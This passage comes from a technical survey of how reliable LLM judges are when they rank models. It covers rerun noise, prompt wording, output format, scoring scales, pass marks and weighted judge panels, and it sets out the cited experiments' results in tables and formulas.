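- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned the verdict label alone.
- The prompt either had no task description or said that the question came from a coding-assistance task, which was false for the mathematics prompts.

The default setup included Arena-Hard's criteria and reasoning but no task description. Yorke ran it three times and the other seven setups twice each, all on one day in October 2026.

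Yorke coded each verdict from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring GPT-4.1 mini, and averaged each prompt's verdicts across the two answer orders. A positive average counts as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The overall score is 50 plus 25 times the mean of these averages over all prompts, so 50 means the two models are level.

The three default runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome from one run to another. The table compares five of the setups.

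| Judge setup | Score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.5 | – | 21.2% | – |
| Coding description added | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

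The last column subtracts the disagreement that reruns alone would produce. For the label-only setup, reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes under the default prompt and 5.6% under the new one, or 13.4% on average. Subtracting that average from the 41.6% disagreement leaves 28.2 points. Subtracting the default prompt's higher rate instead still leaves 20.5 points.

Putting accuracy first changed more outcomes than a rerun did, but it moved the score by only half a point. The coding description had even less effect, and on coding prompts, where it was true, its effect was indistinguishable from that of a rerun.

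The label-only prompt lowered the score by 4.1 points, but it also omitted several other instructions, including those to write an answer first and to correct mistakes. The prompts in the two accuracy-first setups are almost identical apart from the output format, and the score fell by 3.5 points there. The format therefore probably caused most of the 4.1-point drop.

Changing the output format can matter as much as changing the judge. In single runs in May 2026, replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge lowered the score by 4.0 points. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points, although 38.3% of outcomes changed.

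The setups that reason first were much less repeatable than those that return a label. Small differences early in a long explanation may grow until they change the verdict, though the reruns don't establish the cause. This may be one reason Yorke's 21.2% is more than double the highest rate Ayyagari measured. The evenly matched pair and using two verdicts per outcome could also contribute.

Yorke had no human labels to test accuracy but did run both models' code for one programming prompt on the three examples in the question. GPT-4.1 mini's code failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, yet in May the judge scored the comparison as a decisive win for GPT-4.1 mini under the default prompt. The judge favored o3-mini under the accuracy-first criteria, but it also did so in an August repeat of the default prompt. This single case cannot show which prompt is generally better.

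### From a lead to a tie

Only GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini could change places in this experiment. GPT-4.1 mini scored above 52 in all nine runs with reasoning and between 49.3 and 50.0 in all eight label-only runs. The drop is too large to be rerun noise, but a score of 49.4 over 500 prompts is effectively a tie, so the label-only prompt removed GPT-4.1 mini's lead without clearly putting o3-mini ahead.

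Even with the default judge prompt, the method of combining verdicts can also change which model is nominally ahead. Arena-Hard's own formula counts a strong preference as three wins and adjusts for length and formatting. On the default run from May, it gives GPT-4.1 mini 48.0%, with a 90% interval from 46.3% to 50.3%.

Rank reversals happen more easily on a longer leaderboard. Yorke added each default run to Arena-Hard's published verdicts on 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28, although its answers and the judge prompt were identical each time. Several neighbouring models score within about two points of one another, so a one-point shift can move GPT-4.1 mini past some of them.

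Yorke does not report its rank under the other prompts. A fair ranking with the label-only prompt would require regrading all 28 models, because the others might lose points too.

### How changed verdicts cancel

Changes in individual verdicts affect the average only if they don't cancel out. Suppose a candidate wins five of ten prompts, ties two and loses three. With half a point for a tie, it scores 6 out of 10. In a rerun, one win becomes a tie, one tie becomes a win, the other tie becomes a loss, and one loss becomes a tie. Four outcomes have changed, but the candidate still has five wins, two ties and three losses.

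The default reruns followed this pattern. Between the first two, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, a net difference of seven. If each of those seven moved by half a win, the score would change by 0.7 points. Chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about ten prompts (the square root of 105), or one point. The score actually changed by 1.2 points, partly because it also depends on how strongly the judge prefers an answer.

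One point is still too much when models are less than a point apart. Cancellation removes only the judge's random error, not the error from testing on a limited set of prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Ayyagari found that four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ten-model ranking were statistically indistinguishable, and attributed this mainly to the sample of prompts, so rerunning the judge would not separate those models.

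Changes cancel out less on a subset of prompts, so a score based on 50 prompts would typically move by about 3 points between runs. The change rate also differs greatly between prompts. When Yorke reran the default setup, 43.4% of tied prompts changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar differences for GPT-4o-mini, with flip rates of 46% on one coding question and 0% on two knowledge questions. A score for a single category may therefore be much noisier than the overall score, especially if the category has many close calls.

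One-sided changes in verdicts do not cancel out. The label-only judge prompt turned the verdicts on 31.4% of prompts into ties and broke the tie on only 6.2%, so the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Ties pull a score toward 50, so they lowered the score of GPT-4.1 mini, which was ahead. But if the new ties had replaced both models' wins in proportion, its score would have fallen only to about 52.4. It fell about three points further, so the label-only prompt was also less favourable to GPT-4.1 mini than to o3-mini. Testing on more prompts would measure such a shift more precisely but would not reduce it.

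Changes in leniency do not cancel out either. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff switched judge models on their exam questions, the share of grading errors that were false passes changed by up to 56.1 percentage points.

### Wording, output format and answer order

An experiment on LLMBar separates these three influences better than Arena-Hard does, because it changes them one at a time and marks each verdict right or wrong. The judge was a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the effect sizes may not hold for newer judges. The table shows four of the prompts that Zeng and colleagues tested. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

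| Judge prompt | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, adversarial pairs | Same verdict after reversing the answers, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Verdict only, with rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Reasoning first, with rules | 94.5% | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Both orders judged and reconciled, with rules | 94.5% | 80.1% | 96.0% |

The first two rows share an output format, so comparing them shows the effect of wording. Under the added rules, the judge must put following the instruction before helpfulness and detail, penalise answers that contain more or less than the instruction asks for, and ignore the order of the answers. These rules raised accuracy on adversarial pairs by 7.7 points. The gain was largest, at 14.5 points, when the worse answer was a good response to a similar but different instruction. On a leaderboard, rules like these would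 mostly lower the scores of candidates whose failures are well written, so they could also change the ranking.

Unlike FollowBench's comparison of prompts, *JudgeSense* (2026) isolates the effect of rewording. It gave 25 judges the same request in different words and compared how well each judge agreed with itself across the rewordings and across repeats of an identical prompt. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one with an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others. Ratings may therefore be more sensitive to wording than other kinds of verdict.

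Asking for reasoning before the verdict lowered GPT-4's accuracy on adversarial pairs from 80.8% to 76.6%, with a drop in all four groups of pairs. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often showed a stronger bias toward the answer that looked better on the surface. So Arena-Hard's default prompt, which requires reasoning, may not give more accurate verdicts than the label-only version.

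Wording had the larger effect on LLMBar, while output format had the larger effect on Arena-Hard. This is probably partly because changing the format on Arena-Hard mostly led the judge to declare more ties. On LLMBar it must choose a winner.

Reversing the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 11.0% of adversarial pairs with the plain prompt and on 9.0% with the rules, so telling the judge to ignore the order helped little. When GPT-4 judged both orders and then settled any conflict, the rate fell to 4.0%, but accuracy stayed at about 80%.

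A verdict that depends on the order of the answers is often little better than a guess. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs with reference verdicts. On pairs where swapping the order changed which answer a judge preferred, the judges' original verdicts matched the reference 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% on the other pairs.

Yorke's setups all average both answer orders, so order cannot explain the differences between them in the same way. Order also doesn't seem to explain rerun noise. In a pilot by Ayyagari, one judge changed 2.86% of its verdicts between runs with the answers in one order and 2.89% with them reversed, and the overall winner was the same.

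### Three rubrics and five judges

The October 2026 study by Ba and colleagues crosses wording with answer order on all 419 LLMBar pairs. It uses three rubrics:

- The standard rubric tells the judge to choose the better or correct answer.
- The strict rubric adds that an answer with any material error in its facts or in following the instruction should lose.
- The evidence-first rubric tells the judge to check factual support and compliance internally before choosing.

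In one pair, the instruction asks for an eight-character password, and the first answer has ten characters while the second has eight. Under the strict rubric, the two extra characters are explicitly a reason for the first answer to lose.

Five open models, including OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 30B and Llama 4 Scout, judged every pair with all three rubrics and in both answer orders, giving 12,570 verdicts. The judges ran at temperature 0 and could reply only with A or B. Because the output format never changed, any difference between rubrics in the same answer order must come from their wording or from random variation between runs. The experiment did not repeat identical prompts to measure that variation.

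Ba and colleagues aimed to predict when a panel's majority verdict is wrong. With the standard rubric and the original answer order, the majority was wrong on 37.1% of the test pairs. They gave each pair a risk score based on the judges' uncertainty and their sensitivity to changes in the rubric and answer order. In the half with the lowest risk scores, the majority was wrong on 23.8%. Because the score combines several signals, this lower error rate does not show that sensitivity to the rubric identifies bad verdicts. They also do not report how often verdicts changed or whether the rubric or the answer order mattered more.

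The way they estimate sensitivity may also hide much of a rubric's effect. Their model describes how strongly a judge prefers answer A:

log-odds of choosing A = a·q + b + δ + κ + ε

Here q is the judges' shared preference on a given pair, a is how strongly this judge responds to q, and b is this judge's general lean toward A. The condition, such as a reversed order or a strict rubric, adds a shift δ common to all judges and a shift κ specific to this judge. The remaining variation is ε.

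δ and κ are each constant across pairs. A constant suits the effect of reversing the answers, which shifts a judge that favours the first position in the same direction each time. But a strict rubric should help answer A in some pairs and answer B in others, and these opposite shifts largely cancel when they are combined into a single value. The model could therefore estimate a small effect for a rubric that changed many verdicts. Comparing the raw verdicts under two rubrics, with the answers in the same order, would avoid this problem.

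## MT-Bench answers graded on different scoring scales

MT-Bench's judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote their own judge prompt for MT-Bench answers, which defines 1 as very poor and 10 as excellent. To test whether judges follow these definitions, they reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 10 meant very poor. A judge that follows the definitions should then give a good answer a low score, while one that habitually treats higher numbers as better may still give it a high score.

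### The scale upside down

Seven judges scored five datasets at temperature 0. One dataset contained 960 MT-Bench answers, scored from 1 to 10. The other four were scored from 1 to 5 and covered summaries, tasks that each have their own rubric (BiGGen-Bench), and two sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Each judge graded its answers twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed scale, using prompts that differed only in the scale.

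To compare the runs, the team converted a reversed MT-Bench score s to 11 − s, so a 2 on the reversed scale counts as a 9. Their measure of bias, the deficit, allows for ordinary rerun noise:

deficit = (share of identical scores in two normal runs) − (share of identical scores in a normal and a reversed run)

Gemma 4 31B repeated 95.6% of its scores in a second normal run but only 62.3% after the reversal, a drop of 33.3 points. GPT-5 mini repeated fewer scores after the reversal, 57.8%, but it repeated only 64.4% in a second normal run, so its drop was 6.7 points.

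| Judge | Deficit on MT-Bench | Deficit in Kendall's tau | Agreement with expert preferences, normal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.3 points | 0 | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.2 points | 0.133 | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.5 points | 0 | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 15.0 points | 0 | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12.4 points | −0.133 | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 12.0 points | 0.133 | 80.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.7 points | 0 | 77.3% |

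Every judge changed more MT-Bench scores after the reversal than in a rerun, and the deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and dataset. The figures for the three GPT models other than gpt-oss are less certain because their intervals are much wider, probably because those models graded smaller samples.

Kim and colleagues also ranked the candidates by average score. The third column shows how much less the ranking from the reversed scale agreed with the normal ranking than a rerun's ranking did. MT-Bench has 160 turns, so 960 answers correspond to six candidates, or 15 pairs, and swapping the order of one pair changes tau by 0.133. For four judges, reversing the scale changed the ranking no more than a rerun did. For two, it changed the order of one more pair than a rerun did, and for gpt-oss-120B, the rerun changed the ranking more.

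BiGGen-Bench shows larger effects. Tau between the normal and reversed rankings was 0.286 for GPT-4o mini and 0.667 for gpt-oss-120B, and two of the seven judges put a different system first. But that dataset has only four candidate systems, so swapping two adjacent ones lowers tau from 1 to 0.667.

The rankings are evidence against the strongest version of the habit, in which a judge ignores the new labels and keeps writing the same numbers. Such a judge would put the candidates in exactly the opposite order. Most of the score changes were probably small, but the deficit counts a move from 9 to 8 as much as a move from 9 to 2. Averaging the normal and converted scores supports this reading, because it changed agreement with the experts on MT-Bench by between −0.2 and +0.7 points. Including many reversed scores in the average would have lowered agreement substantially.

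An unfamiliar scale might also make a judge less consistent, which would inflate the deficit. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o mini on part of the summary data. The model repeated 90.2% of its scores on the normal scale and 86.6% on the reversed one, but only 65.0% of its scores matched across the two scales. Inconsistency therefore explains little of that judge's deficit.

Instruction following may suffer less than other criteria. BiGGen-Bench labels its tasks by ability, and for gpt-oss-120B the deficit on instruction-following tasks was within the 2-point margin that the team treats as negligible. The team suggests that judges are steadier when they can check an answer against something outside it, such as a source text, but notes that safety was among the worst affected despite its fairly explicit criteria.

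The proposed remedy is to grade in both directions and average the scores. Much of the benefit may come from running the judge twice. Across 20 combinations of judge and dataset, mixing directions never clearly beat both alternatives, two normal runs and two reversed runs.

### How a scale can change the order

Leaderboard designers rarely reverse a scale, but they do choose how many points it has and sometimes set a pass mark. These choices can change the ranking of candidates even when the judge interprets the scale correctly.

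Judges often give high scores, and a scale cannot separate answers that share its top score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026), a second study from the same group, Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 mini grade 2,284 of its own answers from 0 to 5, and it gave 78.9% of them a 5. If two models mostly get 5s, their order depends almost entirely on their failures, so a model with many outstanding answers can rank below one that is merely good but fails less badly. The severity of this problem depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, two gpt-oss judges spread their scores over a 1-to-10 scale, while Qwen3 235B put most of its scores near 10.

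A pass mark creates a different problem, because it turns a small difference in score into the difference between success and failure. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two models, and the leaderboard then counts 7 or more as a pass:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 9 | 60 | 10 |
| Answers scoring 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Answers scoring 6 | 40 | 20 |
| Average score | 7.8 | 7.0 |
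| Pass rate with a pass mark of 7 | 60% | 80% |
| Pass rate with a pass mark of 8 | 60% | 10% |

For the same answers and judge scores, Model A has the higher average, but Model B leads by 20 points when the scores are converted to pass or fail. Raising the pass mark to 8 puts A ahead by 50 points.

The example also shows that leniency matters more with a pass mark, because a uniform shift in scores can reverse a ranking by passes without changing a ranking by averages. If a stricter judge took one point off every score, the averages would fall to 6.8 and 6.0, and A would still lead by 0.8. With the pass mark at 7, A would still pass 60%, but B would drop from 80% to 10%.

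Judges may also disagree about the middle of the scale, even if they all give 10 to full compliance and 1 to complete failure. If an answer satisfies two of its three constraints, one judge might give it a 6 for being mostly right, and another might give it a 2 for breaking an instruction. The first judge favours candidates with many near misses, and the second favours candidates that either succeed or fail outright. Scoring like the first judge's could partly explain the compressed scores that Qwen-72B-Chat gives as a judge on MT-Bench-101.

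*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) is an extreme case, although it ranks judges instead of candidates. Its judges may answer 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers converted every 0.5 into whichever of the other two verdicts was correct, the new ranking of judges was almost unrelated to the old one (a Spearman rank correlation of 0.03, where 1 means the same order). The conversion counted every 0.5 as a correct answer, which favored the judges that gave 0.5 more often.

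### Yes/no, five points and ten points compared

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have ranked candidates on one instruction-following benchmark using all three scales and compared the results with human verdicts. The available evidence covers only part of this question.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* used GPT-5 mini to grade 541 IFEval answers on three scales, then converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100. The average was 83.2 on the 0–5 scale, 81.4 on the 0–10 scale, and 82.5 on the 0–100 scale. Although the averages differed only modestly, 20.0% of the answers moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales. If the judge used whole numbers, rounding cannot explain shifts that large, because every score on the 0–10 scale is within 10 points of a mark on the 0–5 scale. Some of the movement may be rerun noise, which the comparison does not subtract. All the answers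 came from one candidate, so the comparison cannot show whether the scale affects rankings.

The same study also tested unusual scales, and the results suggest that judges tend to give familiar numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5 mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100. On IFEval, 92.9% of its scores on this scale were more than 10 points away from its scores on the 0-to-5 scale. Telling the judge to give excellent answers the maximum score reduced that share to 54.3%. A benchmark can avoid most of these discrepancies by using an ordinary scale and stating what earns the top score.

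In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 graduate students and six judge models to score the same 150 items on three scoring ranges. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average judge score with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical and falls if one group consistently scores higher.

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
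|---|---|---|---|
| All six benchmarks | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| MT-Bench only | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0-to-5 range did best overall and the 0-to-10 range did worst, but on MT-Bench the 0-to-10 range came first. With only 25 MT-Bench items, that advantage could easily be chance. Raters could give fractional scores on every range, such as 4.5 out of 5, so the experiment compares the size of the numbers rather than how many scores are available.

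Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) come closest to the full comparison in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They collected answers from 22 models to 1,000 prompts, and for each prompt they compared a judge's ranking of the 22 answers with GPT-5 mini's ranking. For the yes/no condition, they asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

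| Judge | Probability of "yes" | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Changing the scale moved the correlation by at most 0.07 for any of the four judges, while changing the judge on the five-point scale moved it by up to 0.12. A fifth judge, Prometheus, could not follow the yes/no prompt. The correlations are low partly because each covers the answers to a single prompt, and a leaderboard that averages over many prompts would be steadier. The scale also made little difference to how often the judges agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench. The four judges picked the preferred answer in 64–66% of pairs using the probability of "yes" and in 65% using scores from 1 to 10.

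However, a probability can rank two answers that would both have received a plain "yes". These results therefore show how much information a yes/no question can get from a judge, not how well a leaderboard would do with yes/no verdicts alone.

### Do finer scales separate strong models?

The argument for a finer scale is that strong models rarely fail outright, so a leaderboard needs to distinguish very good answers from good ones. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score each answer in a pair separately, on both a five-point and a ten-point scale, and compared the scores with GPT-4's preferences.

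Averaged over the 12 judges, moving from the five-point scale to the ten-point scale cut ties from 53% of pairs to 36%. The share of pairs in the right order rose by 9.4 percentage points and the share in the wrong order by 8.2, so on balance about 53% of the newly separated pairs were in the right order, barely better than chance. If a tie counts as half right, overall agreement rose from 60.4% to 61.0%.

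Individual judges differed widely from the average. Llama 3 70B put about 72% of the newly separated pairs in the right order, and Qwen2.5 70B about 42%. A finer scale is therefore useful only with a judge that can make finer distinctions. These pairs came from a general preference dataset, and telling two leading models apart is probably harder.

More options don't necessarily help in pairwise comparison either. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a simple choice between two answers matched the reference preferences better overall than the five-level verdict that Arena-Hard uses. That test measured agreement on individual pairs, so five levels could still rank models better.

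### Are yes/no verdicts easier to check?

Anyone can check a judge's verdict that an answer stays under 80 words, but showing that an answer deserved a 7 rather than an 8 is much harder. Yes/no verdicts also let organisers estimate how often a judge passes answers that break an instruction and fails answers that follow it. Scores from 1 to 10 allow this only if organisers set a pass mark.

*ARE-bench* had a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge mark the same 9,874 checklist items. They agreed on 92.8% of them, or 0.717 after correction for chance. Of the 715 disagreements, 648 were items that Qwen passed and DeepSeek failed, so the judges differ mainly in leniency. A human could label those 648 items to show which judge was right. Nobody has published such labels yet, and the agreement rate alone doesn't measure accuracy.

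Combining the verdicts into an all-or-nothing score brings back the problem of the pass mark. On a subset of 20 tasks, rankings by three *ARE-bench* judges agreed less when a task counted only if every item passed (average Spearman correlation 0.903) than when the score was the share of items passed (0.952).

A checklist can still produce fine-grained scores. An answer judged on three constraints can score 0, 1, 2 or 3, and SysBench scores each candidate model by averaging about 5,950 verdicts. But a checklist cannot separate two models that satisfy every constraint. A score from 1 to 10 might, but it would separate them on general quality rather than compliance. Scores from FollowBench's 0-to-10 prompt, which covered general quality, agreed least with human verdicts on compliance. If strong models tie on a checklist, harder constraints would separate them on the ability the benchmark is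 meant to measure.

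## Rankings compared across panels of judge models

A benchmark can combine the verdicts of several judges into one ranking. If every judge counts equally, a judge that can barely tell good answers from bad has as much influence as one that distinguishes them well. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each judge by how sharply it separates the candidates, which it estimates without human labels. The researchers selected 20 judges of different sizes and families. Access problems left 18 for their own dataset, and their ranking of models from Chatbot Arena uses ten.

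### Weighting judges without an answer key

The method extends the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into scores. Each candidate i has a score sᵢ, and each judge k has a discrimination γₖ, which is always positive. The probability that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ·(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If γ is 1 for every judge, this is the ordinary equal-weight model. In one of the team's experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking had a γ of 3.51 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 had 0.046. When two candidates' scores differ by 1, Kimi would pick the higher-scoring one 97% of the time and the distilled model would pick it 51% of the time.

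A program estimates the scores and the discriminations together:

1. It starts with a guess for every s and γ and calculates how probable each recorded verdict is under those guesses. A tie counts as half a win for each side.
2. If a candidate wins more often than the guesses predict, its score rises. The adjustment is proportional to the judge's γ, so sharper judges move the scores more.
3. If a judge sides with the higher-scoring candidate more often than predicted, its γ rises. If it does so less often, its γ falls.
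4. The program repeats these adjustments until the values settle. Doubling every score and halving every γ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so it also fixes the scale by making the scores add up to 0 and the discriminations multiply to 1.

There is no answer key, so γ measures how strongly a judge follows the ranking that the whole panel's verdicts produce. Xu and colleagues warn that it does not measure correctness.

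The table shows the top of their Chatbot Arena ranking, with 95% intervals.

| Candidate model | Weighted score | Interval | Equal-weight score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.728 | 0.515 to 0.941 | 0.942 | 0.820 to 1.064 |
| Claude-v1 | 0.725 | 0.513 to 0.938 | 1.106 | 0.978 to 1.234 |
| Claude-Instant-v1 | 0.701 | 0.488 to 0.915 | 1.088 | 0.936 to 1.239 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.431 | 0.296 to 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.507 to 0.724 |

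When all ten judges count equally, GPT-4 comes third, behind two Claude models. With weighting it comes first, which Xu and colleagues call a correction, since most people considered GPT-4 the best model at the time. But its weighted lead over Claude-v1 is only 0.003, so the two are effectively tied. Still, the comparison shows that the Claude models' apparent lead depended on equal weighting.

Across all 20 models in the table, the two methods order 13 of the 190 pairs differently. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996, which is the best evidence that it helps. The choice of method mattered less on the team's own dataset of 45 models and 36,000 comparisons, where both methods ranked the same two models first and second and ordered about 2% of pairs differently.

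In simulations, the equal-weight intervals contained the true score less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The weighted intervals contained it close to the intended 95% of the time. The team generated the simulated verdicts from its own statistical model, so the results show the harm from ignoring differences between judges if that model is right. They don't test how well the model describes real judges.

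On real data, the team reports that weighting narrows the average interval by 5.4% for Chatbot Arena and by 13.5% for its own dataset. These comparisons are misleading because the two methods put scores on different scales. On Chatbot Arena, the weighted scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the equal-weight scores from −0.82 to 1.11. The average interval covers 20% of the score range with weighting and 14% without. On the team's larger dataset, it covers about 10% with either method. Some of the extra width probably reflects uncertainty about the overall scale of the scores, which doesn't affect the ranking. The framework can also calculate intervals for the difference between two candidates, which would avoid this problem.

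### When the order survives

In *Omni-Persona*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a change of judge on models that process text, images and sound. The candidate model must recognise a person from stored profiles and answer a question about them. In 359 of the 750 questions, the person is missing from the profiles and the candidate should decline to answer. A program checks the responses to these questions for phrases that signal a refusal, and GPT-5.4 mini judges the responses to the other 391. The main score is the share of all 750 questions that the candidate gets right.

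The team regraded the answerable questions for 11 models with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 80.6% to 92.1% of verdicts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 to 0.81. Like the Fleiss' kappa reported for MT-Bench-101, it corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each pass half of the answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

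Both new judges kept the same model in first place. The Spearman correlation between the new and original main rankings was 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.89 for Gemini. For the answerable questions alone, the correlations were only 0.66 and 0.63. With 11 models, a correlation of 0.66 means a model typically moved two or three places, compared with one or two at 0.91.

The main ranking is steadier partly because the program grades nearly half of it, and changing the judge cannot affect those grades. FollowBench also combines code with a judge, so its overall ranking could likewise be stable while the order on the judge-graded constraints is less stable.

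Other benchmarks report similar rankings after a change of judge. *Omni-Workspace* (2026) tests assistants on office tasks, *MiroEval* (2026) tests systems that research a topic and write a report, and *OmniCoT* (2026) tests reasoning about panoramic images. The table also includes *ARE-bench*, whose agents carry out research tasks.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Judges | Agreement between rankings | First place |
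|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-Persona*, main score | 11 | 3 | Spearman 0.89 and 0.91 | Unchanged |
| *Omni-Workspace* | 18 | 3 | Tau 0.95 to 0.97 | Unchanged |
| *ARE-bench*, share of items passed | 7 | 3 | Spearman 0.93 to 0.96 | Unchanged |
| *MiroEval* | 6 | 2 | Tau 1 | Unchanged |
| *OmniCoT* | 5 | 2 | Spearman 1 | Unchanged |

The coefficients for *Omni-Workspace*, which ranks 18 models, correspond to two judges disagreeing on the order of two or four of the 153 pairs. All three judges ranked the top three models in the same order. For *ARE-bench*, the correlations correspond to one or two swaps between neighbouring models. In *MiroEval*, switching from GPT judges to Gemini judges changed the scores considerably but did not change the order of the six systems. Rewording the GPT judge's prompt lowered the overall scores by only 0.5 to 1.6 points and also left the order unchanged.

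*Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to a user's mistaken beliefs, counts a reversal only when a new judge swaps the order of two candidates whose scores differ by a statistically significant amount. It reports no such reversals. This criterion separates real disagreements between judges from swaps between candidates whose scores were too close to distinguish.

### Two suites closer to instruction following

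Unlike those benchmarks, *ComplexIF* (2026) mainly tests adherence to instructions, using conversations that contain many constraints. Code grades what it can, and three judge models grade the rest, all using the same saved responses from 14 models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 as judge passed 68.1% of tasks, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. The most lenient and strictest judges therefore differ by about 7 points, while two neighbouring Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, are only 1.8 points apart on the three-judge average. As with MT-Bench-101, scores from different judges are not comparable.

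Differences in leniency between judges were fairly consistent across candidates, which helps preserve the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. GPT-OSS 120B was an exception, because it was the most lenient judge of its own answers. It gave itself 62.0%, 2.3 points below the average it gave all the models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 put it 6.6 and 4.4 points below their averages. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so would a narrower spread in GPT-OSS 120B's scores, and one candidate is not enough to tell which. Either way, the shift of 2 to 4 points relative to the judges' averages is larger than the gap between the two Sonnet models.

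*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models understand long conversations, used three judge models to grade 22 models. Qwen 3.6 gave the highest average score, 63.8%, compared with 60.1% from DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 59.0% from GPT-5.2. The judges' rankings still had Spearman correlations of at least 0.98. All three judges put GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4, by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

### High correlation with a different winner

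Even a correlation of 0.98 between two judges' results doesn't guarantee that they rank the same model first. Suppose one judge gives ten models scores of 90, 89, 88, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20. A second judge gives the first three 88, 89 and 90 and agrees exactly on the rest. The first- and third-placed models then swap places.

Spearman's correlation depends on d, the number of places each model moves, and n, the number of models:

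Spearman correlation = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

The first and third models each move two places, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/990, or 0.95. Only three of the 45 pairs have changed order. Everyone can see that the model with 90 is better than the model with 40, and the ten-model ranking contains many such easy pairs. Adding ten more weak models makes the agreement look better still, although the judges disagree about the leaders exactly as before:

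| Models included | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top three only | 3 of 3 | −1 | −1 |
| All ten | 3 of 45 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| All ten and ten weaker models | 3 of 190 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

*Hy-MultiTurn* ranks 22 models. Swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list would still give a correlation of 0.988, so its published minimum of 0.98 does not rule out a different winner. *OmniCoT* chose its five models because they differed widely in performance, so any two competent judges should rank them identically. MT-Bench-101 avoided the problem of models that are too easy to rank by having its second judge grade only the top five. *Omni-Workspace* reports that the top three models kept their order, which is more informative than its correlation coefficients.

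### When the order changes

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) compared judges on writing tasks with no correct answer. Sixteen models wrote marketing insights and campaign ideas for 100 brands, and 678 marketing professionals compared 11,012 pairs of answers. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each judged the same pairs with three different prompts. Across the three writing tasks, the 27 correlations with the human ranking range from 0.04 to 0.63, and 16 are 0.35 or lower.

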